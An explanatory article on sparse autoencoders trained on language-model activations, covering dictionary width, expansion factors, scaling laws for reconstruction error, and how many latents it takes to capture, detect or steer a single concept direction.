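# Sparse autoencoder width and the number of latents needed to capture one concept direction

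## Sparse autoencoders, their width, and concepts as directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge. They choose the dictionary's size before training. The usual measure is the expansion factor, which is the number of dictionary entries divided by the number of dimensions in the activations. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives a range of 2 to over 100.

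Even if a network stores a concept along a single direction, an SAE often uses several latents to capture it. The number depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary and on what the latents will be used for.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every layer, represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The vector's length, d, is the model's hidden size. SAEs most often take their input from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

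The linear representation hypothesis holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions in this space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give a formal version, which in slightly simplified notation reads

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here h(x) is the activation on input x, f_j(x) is the strength of property j in that input, and w_j is the direction for that property. A feature is a property that the network represents in this or a similar way. Under the hypothesis, for example, there is a vector w_animal, and activations on text about animals lie further along it than activations on text about tax law. "Dog" and "cat" may have their own directions, which plausibly overlap with the animal direction because much of what is true of dogs is true of animals in general. Some features do not fit the hypothesis. Days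 of the week, for instance, seem to lie on a circle in a plane.

A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another. A model that represents more than d features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap causes what Shi and colleagues call interference, in which a measurement along w_animal also picks up a little of every overlapping feature active on the same token. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs.

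Their smallest example packs two features into one dimension. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the model stores only the difference, h = f₁ − f₂. The positive part of h estimates the first feature, and the positive part of −h estimates the second. These estimates are wrong only when both features are on, because the features then cancel. This happens with probability p², so the estimates recover 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% at p = 0.05. A purely linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. The improvement comes from clipping negative values to zero, which SAE encoders also do.

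Larger spaces are roomier than one might guess. Among n unit vectors in d dimensions, some pair must have a cosine (in absolute value) of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

which is the Welch bound. For 131,072 directions in 3,584 dimensions it comes to 0.016. Learned directions can of course sit much closer together than this floor requires, but a dictionary 37 times larger than the space need not be crowded.

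Individual neurons, the coordinates of the vector, are hard to interpret because many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation, but polysemanticity can also occur without it. For example, if two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, lists this as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons of MLPs (a model's feed-forward sublayers) are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. This weakens the general case for SAEs, but largely doesn't affect the case for using them on the residual stream,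 where the coordinates have no activation function of their own to single them out.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, split the superposition hypothesis into four assumptions: activations decompose into independent features; each feature has a direction, and its strength is the length along that direction; few features are active at once; and there are more features than dimensions. An SAE has all four built into its design, so it will return a sparse sum of directions whether or not the network stores information that way. A tidy decomposition is therefore not evidence by itself that the assumptions hold.

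### The two layers of an SAE

The baseline version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) has an encoder that turns an activation h of d numbers into n latent values, and a decoder that turns those values back into d numbers:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

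W_enc is an n × d matrix, W_dec is d × n, and the b terms are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the n hidden units is a latent, and column i of W_dec is the decoder direction of latent i. A latent with the value 2 adds twice its decoder direction to the reconstruction. Older papers use "feature" both for the hidden unit and for the property in the network. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" for the hidden unit to keep the two apart, which matters when counting how many latents it takes to capture one property.

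Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Without some sparsity constraint, a wide SAE could reconstruct h from a dense mixture of latents that would be no easier to interpret than h itself. However, the L1 penalty also shrinks every positive value, including those of latents that should be active, because shrinking a value reduces the penalty even when the same latents fire.

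Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty with an activation function called TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2$$

Lieberum et al. use a third design, JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and the loss directly penalises the number of active latents. Under TopK, a latent for "animal" can be set to zero on a token because k other latents are stronger there, whereas under JumpReLU it is active whenever its own value exceeds its threshold. Partly for this reason, He et al. train with TopK and convert to thresholds afterwards.

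Latent values cannot be negative in any of these designs, so an SAE can add a decoder direction but never subtract it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the resulting set of reconstructions as a cone. If a network uses one end of an axis for "animal" and the other for "machine", the SAE needs at least two latents to cover the axis.

The encoder is also deliberately simple. It uses one matrix multiplication and a threshold, although an iterative solver could find a better sparse code. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for this choice, which is that the network's own layers may be unable to use a code that only a solver can find. The argument's proponents did not test it.

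### Width, expansion factor and L0

The width n is the total number of latents. The expansion factor is n/d. L0 is the number of latents active on one input.

Suppose activations have 4 dimensions and the SAE has 12 latents, so the expansion factor is 3. On the token "dog", latent 2 fires at 1.5 and latent 7 at 0.5. The reconstruction is 1.5 times the second decoder direction plus 0.5 times the seventh, plus the offset, and L0 is 2. On the token "mortgage", four latents fire, so the average L0 over the two tokens is 3. TopK keeps the count at k for every token, but for ReLU and JumpReLU, papers report an average L0, and the count can vary widely between tokens.

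*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen Team, is a set of open SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models. The SAEs for Qwen3-8B have 65,536 latents on activations of 4,096 dimensions, an expansion factor of 16, and k is 50 or 100. At k = 50, fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on any token. If the trainer doubles n and keeps k at 50, each token still gets 50 directions, but they are chosen from twice as many. The reconstruction error falls in a fairly regular way as n grows.

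Papers usually report only the width, so readers have to look up d. The labels are rounded powers of two, so "16K" means 16,384 and "1M" means 1,048,576. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's technical report on that model family, gives hidden sizes of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 for its three models. The conversions below use those sizes and the sizes of a few other commonly studied models.

| Model and site | d | Width n | Expansion factor |
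|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 2,304 | 16,384 | 7.1x |
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 2,304 | 1,048,576 | 455x |
| Gemma 2 9B, residual stream | 3,584 | 16,384 | 4.6x |
| Gemma 2 9B, residual stream | 3,584 | 131,072 | 36.6x |
| Gemma 2 9B, residual stream | 3,584 | 1,048,576 | 293x |
| Gemma 2 9B, attention output | 4,096 | 16,384 | 4x |
| Gemma 2 27B, residual stream | 4,608 | 131,072 | 28.4x |
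| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 768 | 131,072 | 171x |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | 4,096 | 32,768 | 8x |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | 4,096 | 131,072 | 32x |
| Qwen3-8B, residual stream | 4,096 | 65,536 | 16x |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, residual stream | 2,048 | 131,072 | 64x |

The same 131,072 latents are 28x d on the largest Gemma 2 model and 171x d on GPT-2 small, OpenAI's much smaller 2019 model. The ratio also depends on where in the model the SAE is trained. Lieberum and colleagues train their attention SAEs on the joined outputs of the attention heads, before the attention layer's final linear map. Gemma 2 9B has 16 heads that each output 256 numbers, so d is 4,096 and a 16K dictionary is exactly 4x.

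Width is a setting chosen by the person training the autoencoder, as Shi and colleagues point out, and the number of features in the network is unknown. The expansion factor is therefore not an estimate of how many features the network represents per dimension. Width also includes dead latents, which never fire. Dictionaries trained on two models with the same expansion factor may not be equally fine, because the number of concepts a model represents need not grow in proportion to its hidden size.

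### Estimating a concept direction

Counting the latents that capture "animal" first requires finding the animal direction without using the SAE. Two common methods start from examples labelled as about animals or not.

The difference of means averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{animal}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{not animal}]$$

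A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the label from v·h + c. The vector v and constant c are usually fitted by logistic regression, and the fitted v is used as the concept direction.

The two vectors can differ a lot, even with unlimited data. The reason is visible in a decomposition that Shi and colleagues give for any linear readout. Write w_a for the true animal direction, f_a for the strength of "animal" in the input, and ξ for whatever part of the activation the features leave out:

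$$v \cdot h = (v \cdot w_a)\,f_a + \sum_{j \neq a} (v \cdot w_j)\,f_j + v \cdot \xi$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from other features. A good probe keeps the interference small by tilting away from the directions of the interfering features, which loses some signal. The difference of means is the average displacement that goes with the label, with no correction for interference.

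A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let "animal" have the direction (1, 0) and a value of either 0 or 1, and let a second feature, "outdoors", have the direction (0.6, 0.8). If outdoor scenes are equally common in texts with and without animals, they cancel in the subtraction and the difference of means is (1, 0), the true direction. A probe with no interference from "outdoors" must be perpendicular to it, which gives (0.8, −0.6), 37° from the difference of means. If animal texts instead score 0.5 higher on "outdoors" on average, the difference of means becomes (1.3, 0.4) because it includes part of the correlated feature. The interference-free probe does not change, so the angle grows to 54°.

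Both vectors are valid, one for writing the concept into an activation and the other for reading it out. Each SAE latent has the same pair, with an encoder row that reads and a decoder direction that writes. He et al. call these the encoder view and the decoder view of a latent. Training commonly starts with the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, but the two can then diverge. Comparing a probe with decoder directions therefore compares a reading vector with writing vectors. In the example above, even a perfect decoder direction for "animal" would have a cosine of only 0.8 with the probe, and an analyst who missed this distinction would look for further latents to make up the difference.

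The difference of means misses a property that changes the spread of activations but not their average. A probe can succeed on a property that the network never uses, since even randomly initialised networks make many functions of their input linearly readable. A probe can also fail on a property that the network does represent, as with the two features in one dimension.

### Three counts for one concept

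The number of latents that a concept needs, its support size m, depends on the job they have to do.

One way for latents to capture a concept is to reconstruct its direction v. In this sense, m is the smallest number of decoder directions whose weighted sum comes within a chosen tolerance of v. Once v is known, finding m is a geometric problem that requires no text. The count depends on the tolerance and on whether negative weights are allowed, since the SAE's own latent values are never negative.

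Detection is a weaker requirement. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives the question "Does this text mention dogs?" as a typical task. Here m is the smallest number of latents that a classifier, called a sparse probe, needs to answer with a given accuracy. Gao and colleagues test the case m = 1 by fitting a separate logistic regression to every latent and keeping the best. The score doesn't depend on the latent's direction in activation space, so a latent can score well by firing on the right texts even if it points nowhere near v.

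Steering means changing what the model does. The standard operation adds a multiple of a direction to the activation,

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v$$

with α positive to strengthen the concept and negative to suppress it. When v comes from an SAE, m is the number of latents whose decoder directions one must add or remove before the behaviour changes as intended. A common way to choose them, as the Qwen Team explain, is to run contrasting sets of examples through the SAE and take the latents whose average values differ most. In one of their case studies a Qwen3 model slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt, and suppressing a single Chinese-language latent stopped it. That establishes that one latent can be enough. A single illustrative case says little about how often it is.

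The three numbers can differ even for a simple concept. A wide SAE might have latents for "dog", "cat", "horse" and twenty other kinds of animal, but none for "animal" itself. The number of latents needed for detection would then depend on the test texts. If nearly all of them are about pets, "dog" and "cat" may be enough. Rebuilding the animal direction would require mixing several decoder directions, so that their shared component adds up while their differences partly cancel. For steering, the "dog" latent alone may well make the model write about an animal, though always a dog. L0 does not reveal these differences, because a typical token mentions one animal and activates one of the twenty-three latents. Researchers call the replacement of a broad latent by narrower ones feature splitting. In a related failure, feature absorption, the SAE does have an "animal" latent, but it does not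 activate on dogs because the "dog" latent represents the animal direction there instead.

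## How reconstruction error falls as the dictionary widens

A wider SAE reconstructs activations more accurately at the same L0. Each doubling of the width brings a modest, fairly predictable gain, at least over the widths researchers have trained. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted the best-known formula for this gain to SAEs for GPT-4. Later measurements on other models mostly show the same trend, but the constants vary a lot between layers.

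The formula predicts the normalised mean squared error (normalised MSE), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1.

### A formula for width and sparsity

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They fitted the error at convergence, the point where more training stops helping, to the width n and the number of active latents k:

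$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. With these values, the formula simplifies to

$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-a(k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}, \qquad a(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$$

At a fixed k, the first term falls as a power law in the SAE's width n, so each doubling of n removes the same fraction of it. The exponent a(k) is 0.163 at k = 32, where a doubling removes 11%, and 0.221 at k = 128, where a doubling removes 14%. Widening the SAE shrinks this term by a larger fraction when more latents are active because γ is negative.

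Although β_k is positive, activating more latents would increase the error only in dictionaries with fewer than about 500 latents. In wider dictionaries, the larger exponent outweighs the factor k^0.26.

The second term does not depend on n, so it acts as a floor. It falls slightly as k grows.

The values below are arithmetic from the published constants, not measured errors.

| Width n | k | Part that shrinks with n | Floor | Normalised MSE |
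|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 (2^17) | 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.42 |
| 1,048,576 (2^20) | 32 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.36 |
| 16,777,216 (2^24) | 32 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.30 |
| 131,072 (2^17) | 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 (2^20) | 128 | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 (2^24) | 128 | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.23 |

At k = 32, making the dictionary 128 times wider lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30. Keeping the original width and raising k from 32 to 128 lowers it to 0.34. Reaching 0.34 by width alone would take about 2.4 million latents, 19 times the original number. Raising k therefore achieves the same error with a much smaller dictionary, but it also leaves an analyst with four times as many active latents to interpret on every token.

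For any one model, d is constant, so doubling the expansion factor means doubling n. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's hidden size, so readers cannot convert the widths in the table to expansion factors.

The formula holds only when k is small compared with d. On GPT-2 small, where d is 768, the error began to depart from the formula at around k = 256, and at k = 512 it depended much less on width. With that many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by using the same few hundred high-variance directions on nearly every token, much as principal component analysis does, so extra latents reduce the error only slightly.

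### Irreducible error

The floor, also called the irreducible error, makes up two-thirds of the predicted total error at k = 32 and 16.8 million latents. Gao and colleagues did not expect to need this term, because a large enough SAE can reconstruct any activation perfectly. They included it because the fits were much worse without it.

Their tentative explanation is that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that reconstruction of the least structured ones improves extremely slowly with width. As a check, they trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions and found an exponent of about 0.04, compared with 0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. At an exponent of 0.04, halving the error takes roughly 33 million times as many latents. The error from such a component looks constant over any trainable range of widths, even though in principle it goes to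 zero.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) proposes curvature as a second source of the floor. If activations lie near a curved surface inside the d-dimensional space, a few active latents miss the part of the surface that bends away from the flat region they span.

To test this, they generated 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions, varying each surface's own dimension (from 4 to 16) and curvature independently. They trained TopK SAEs on each surface with k = 32 and expansion factors from 2 to 32. Among surfaces of at least 7 dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variance in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variance in the error that remained at the largest width, and dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly, as expected, since 32 active latents had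 at most 16 dimensions to cover.

This is good evidence that curvature can produce an apparent floor. Zaher and colleagues also argue that, at small k, some of this error would remain even with infinitely many latents. That seems to conflict with the observation that a wide enough dictionary has a latent pointing at every activation. They conclude more cautiously that the remaining error falls only slowly over trainable widths, and they leave open what happens in the limit.

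### Training cost and model size

Wider SAEs also need more data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. Going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million on GPT-4 would therefore take about 23 times as many tokens. Each token would also take more compute to process, because the encoder computes a value for every latent. The wider SAE would need roughly 3,000 times the total compute to lower the predicted error from 0.42 to 0.30.

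Since the number of training tokens grows more slowly than the number of latents, the average latent gets less training as the dictionary widens. In this example it would be active on fewer than a fifth as many training tokens. Gao and colleagues point out that the trend must break eventually, because each latent's share of the training signal would otherwise approach zero. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens but lacked the compute to reach convergence, so they left it out of the series of converged SAEs. The 2^24 rows in the table above are therefore extrapolations.

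Across a series of language models with GPT-4's architecture, larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error at k = 32, and their error fell more slowly with width. Some of this may come from holding k constant, because 32 active latents had to reconstruct a longer vector in the larger models.

### Measurements on other models

Later in 2024, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues found a similar power law for text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one vector. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts of scientific papers, with expansion factors from 2 to 9 and k from 16 to 128. The exponent for width rose with k from 0.12 to 0.18. The GPT-4 formula gives 0.13 at k = 16 and 0.22 at k = 128, so the two sets of results are close despite the different data.

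In the broadest check so far, Zaher and colleagues measured the error of 844 residual-stream SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In nearly every layer the wider SAEs had lower error at matched L0, but the exponent varied a great deal. It was high near the input, fell to a low in the middle layers, and peaked again about five-sixths of the way through. At three layers of the 2B model it ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, which means that quadrupling the width would lower the error by 15% to 27%.

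The exponent peaked at five-sixths depth, within about 0.03 of 0.181, the value the GPT-4 formula gives at k = 50. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the GPT-4 formula includes a floor and leaving one out makes the exponent smaller. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, too few to estimate a floor, so Zaher and colleagues fitted a plain power law there. When they fitted a floor at three layers of Gemma 2 2B, the exponents rose to between 0.38 and 0.40, about twice the GPT-4 value. The formula's general shape seems to hold for Gemma 2, but its constants do not.

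Much of the variation in the exponent between layers follows the geometry of the activations. Zaher and colleagues estimated curvature by fitting a flat region to each activation's 30 nearest neighbours, repeating this with 200 neighbours, and measuring how much more variance the second fit left unexplained. This estimate accounted for 98% of the variation in the exponent across the layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. It also predicted the exponent in held-out blocks of layers better than depth alone did. Curvature and dimension rise and fall together in these models, so these correlations cannot separate their effects as the experiments on artificial surfaces can.

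Some SAEs did not follow the trend. In the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents had higher error than those with 16,384 at an L0 of 50. In layers with more than two widths, most of the points that did not fit the expected curve came from the two largest sizes, about 524,000 and 1 million latents. Insufficient training is a likely reason, since Gemma Scope's training budgets grew more slowly than its widths. Fully trained SAEs might therefore show a steeper trend than the released ones.

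In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor that covers the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists residual-stream SAEs with 16K and 256K latents for every layer. At four layers of each model, it adds widths of 64K and 1M, with target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. Four widths are enough to estimate a floor, so fitting the formula to these SAEs could show how the floor changes with model size. The Gemma 2 collection is less suited to this because only its 2B and 9B models have layers with several widths.

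### Loss after substituting the reconstruction

Another way to judge a reconstruction is to substitute it for the original activation in the language model and measure how much worse the predictions become. Gao and colleagues did this with their SAE of 16 million latents.

Earlier work had compared the loss after replacing one layer's activations with their reconstructions to the loss after setting those activations to zero. By that standard, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the model's performance. However, zeroing the residual stream damages predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the reconstructions, which was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

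With k fixed and only the width varied, downstream loss fell regularly as MSE fell. The relationship is less reliable across layers and token positions. In the last two layers of GPT-2 small, normalised MSE was lower than in earlier layers, but substituting the reconstruction damaged predictions more. The first token of a passage was also unusually easy to reconstruct, yet errors there had unusually severe effects, probably because later tokens rely on that activation in the attention layers.

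The harm a reconstruction error does depends on more than its size. Zaher and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions raised the loss several times more than adding random noise of the same magnitude as the error. This suggests that the part of the activation that SAEs miss includes information the model uses.

### Why lower error is weak evidence of better latents

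A wider SAE can have lower error without having found more of the network's features. Gao and colleagues note that comparing errors across widths is not a fair test, because a wider SAE has a looser bottleneck. With k = 32, the choice of active latents can carry about 426 bits of information at 131,072 latents and about 650 bits at 16.8 million, since each doubling of the width adds one bit per active latent. This extra capacity would reduce error somewhat even if the new latents meant nothing to a human reader.

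An SAE with unlimited width and k = 1 (one active latent per input) could have a latent for every possible direction. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly without finding any structure in the data.

The same thing can happen on a small scale. Suppose every activation is a mixture of two features, "animal" and "outdoors", with directions at right angles, and all proportions are equally common. Two latents with k = 2 can represent every mixture exactly. Now take k = 1 and space three latents evenly between the two directions, at 15°, 45° and 75°. Each latent reconstructs the mixtures closest to it, and the average error is 2.3% of the squared length. Six latents, each covering a 15° slice, reduce this to 0.6%. Doubling the width cuts the error by three-quarters, but none of the six latents points along "animal" or "outdoors".

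No one can get near this limit in realistic spaces. If activations were spread evenly over all directions in 768 dimensions, an SAE with k = 1 would need around 10^200 latents to reach an error of 0.3. But real activations are far more concentrated, and SAEs with moderate k could still use some of their latents this way.

Experiments where the true directions are known also show that reconstruction quality and recovery of those directions can diverge. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from a dictionary of known directions, with about 60 active per sample, and trained several kinds of SAE on them. They scored recovery by pairing each learned direction with a true one and averaging the cosine similarities. The results for two designs follow, where R² is the share of variance the SAE reconstructs.

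| True directions | SAE design | R² | Recovery of true directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | ReLU | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 3,072 | TopK | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 9,216 | ReLU | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| 9,216 | TopK | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | ReLU | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 12,288 | TopK | 0.40 | 0.18 |

With 9,216 true directions, the two designs had similar error, but one recovered most of the dictionary and the other very little. With 12,288, the TopK SAE had lower error than the other design but recovered the true directions less well. Its recovery score of 0.18 is barely above the roughly 0.14 that random directions would get. Reconstruction error can therefore be a poor guide to whether the latents are right. These tests don't show that widening an SAE makes recovery worse, because they compare designs on the same data and don't vary the width alone.

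The SAE in the first row shows the opposite mismatch. It learned nearly all the right directions but missed a third of the variance. Most of that error came from the encoder. When Choi and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and solved for the best latent values on each sample, R² rose from 0.66 to 0.89. Reconstruction error therefore depends on the quality of both the dictionary and the encoder, while an analyst looking for a concept's decoder direction cares mainly about the dictionary.

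Reconstruction error is also a bad measure of whether an SAE has captured a particular concept. If a concept appears on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 10% of the variance there, missing it completely would raise the normalised MSE by only about 0.00001. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, therefore recommends treating reconstruction, sparsity, the ability to distinguish meanings, and downstream loss as separate outcomes.

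More direct tests of the latents give mixed results. *CE-Bench* (2025), an automated benchmark of interpretability, compared 15 SAEs at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and scored wider ones higher, across widths of 4K, 16K and 65K. Gao and colleagues also found that simple text patterns generally explained latents better in wider SAEs. But O'Neill and colleagues found that a language model predicted latent activity more accurately in their smaller SAEs, probably because those latents represented broader topics. Their smaller SAEs also had a lower k, so width may not be the cause. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that the share of latents that reappear in a second training run falls as width grows.

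## What added latents are spent on

A wider SAE can use its extra latents to represent new features or to divide old ones more finely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats this as an allocation problem, in which the best SAE divides a fixed number of latents among features to minimize the loss. Depending on the features, each may get a single latent, or most of the latents may go to a few common features. The model comes from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024), which used it to describe how a whole network divides its capacity among the parts of its training data.

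### Splitting the loss by feature

In the model, an activation is a sum of features, each confined to its own subspace. "Animal" might occupy a single direction, while the days of the week would need a plane. Feature i is present on a fraction p_i of inputs. Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent fires only when one particular feature is present, its decoder direction lies inside that feature's subspace, and all the subspaces are at right angles.

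Because of the right angles, the squared errors on separate features add up, by Pythagoras' theorem. The sparsity penalty adds up too, since it is a sum over latents and each latent belongs to one feature. The average loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = n$$

where n is the width, n_i is the number of latents that feature i receives, and L_i(n_i) is the lowest loss an SAE can reach on that feature with n_i latents.

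These are strong assumptions. An SAE that finds one feature per latent at an expansion factor above 1 must violate the last assumption, because it has more features than dimensions. Feature absorption also breaks the one-to-one match between latents and features. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge both problems and accept them to keep the mathematics simple. TopK SAEs fit the model less well than ReLU or JumpReLU SAEs, because only k latents can be active on each token, so the losses from features on the same token no longer simply add.

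### Features that need one latent

In the simplest case, every feature is a single direction that is either present with strength 1 or absent. Without a latent for a feature, the SAE incurs a loss of 1 whenever the feature appears. One latent reconstructs it perfectly and leaves only the sparsity penalty λ, and a second latent doesn't reduce the loss further. If feature i appears with probability p_i, a latent for it reduces the expected loss by p_i(1 − λ). The loss is therefore lowest when n latents represent the n most common features, one each, and a wider SAE adds rarer features in order of frequency. If features also differ in strength, a rare but strong feature can get a latent before a common but weak one.

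Now suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α). With α = 0.5, the 100th feature is 1,000 times rarer than the first. The features still without a latent contribute

$$\sum_{i>n} p_i \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

which is a power law in width, like the part of the GPT-4 formula that shrinks with n. At α = 0.5, each doubling of the width removes 29% of this loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had used the same argument for language models themselves, on the hypothesis that these learn discrete skills in order of how often the training data requires them.

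Experiments with known features broadly support the ordering by frequency. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When the features differed in frequency, every SAE design tested captured only the most frequent ones. The same seems to hold for the more realistic artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which have 16,384 features with correlations and hierarchies that the allocation model leaves out. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) treats SAEs with 4,096 latents as learning roughly the 4,096 most frequent of these features.

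Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a similar conclusion without requiring feature directions to be at right angles. They assume that sparse combinations of feature directions never come close to cancelling out, and that for any two features, some inputs contain one without the other. Under these conditions, they prove that an SAE too small to hold every feature still recovers the most common ones, provided its sparsity is suitable and its error is near the minimum. A wider SAE therefore recovers the same features plus some less common ones.

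A small dictionary wouldn't obviously contain single features, because it could instead have one latent for a frequent combination, such as a tree beside a pavement. But it would then need a second latent to cancel the pavement when describing a tree on its own. Separate latents for "tree" and "pavement" can describe either object alone with one active latent.

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the latents at a width of 4,096 had a match in every wider SAE. If these latents had each covered one part of some larger feature, wider SAEs would be expected to replace them with latents for smaller parts. The result is good evidence that the most common features behave roughly as the simple case predicts. It is weaker evidence about how SAEs use their added latents, since 4,096 latents are only 3% of the widest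 dictionary.

### Features that keep absorbing latents

Some features can make use of many latents. If a feature's values lie along a curve or surface, also called a feature manifold, an SAE can cover it with latents that each fire on one part. This is called tiling. Michaud and colleagues represent it with the loss curve

$$L_i(n_i) = n_i^{-\beta}$$

When β is small, a feature's loss keeps falling as latents are added, but slowly. At β = 0.25, doubling a feature's latents lowers its loss by 16%.

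At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot reduce the total loss. The saving from one more latent, p_i β n_i^−(1+β), must therefore be equal for all features that have latents, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

The SAE stops finding features at about the rank where n_i falls to 1. That rank is the number of features found, D(n).

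If β is larger than α, then γ is below 1 and D(n) grows in proportion to the width, but features can still take several latents each. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, a wide SAE has about four latents for every feature it finds.

If β is smaller than α, then γ is above 1 and the most common features keep a fixed share of the dictionary however wide it gets. The number of features found grows more slowly than the width:

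$$D(n) \propto n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the exponent is 1.25/1.5, or 0.83, so an SAE 1,000 times wider finds about 316 times as many features. With the same values, the most common feature takes about 18% of the latents in a very wide SAE, and the 100 most common together take 64%.

The table shows what the formulas give for wide SAEs when α = 0.5.

| Loss curve of each feature | Loss falls as | Features found by an SAE 1,000 times wider |
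|---|---|---|
| One latent is enough | n^−0.5 | 1,000 times as many |
| β = 1 | n^−0.5 | 1,000 times as many |
| β = 0.25 | n^−0.25 | 316 times as many |
| β = 0.05 | n^−0.05 | 126 times as many |

The loss exponent is the smaller of α and β, and measurements of error against width cannot show which one it is. An exponent of about 0.2, similar to the one in the GPT-4 formula, could come from features with α = 0.2 that need few latents each, or from β = 0.2 and a larger α, in which case most of the dictionary would be tiles.

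A single manifold feature with β below α can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a numerical simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most common feature was a manifold, with β far below α = 0.5, and every other feature needed one latent. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE captured only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to the manifold.

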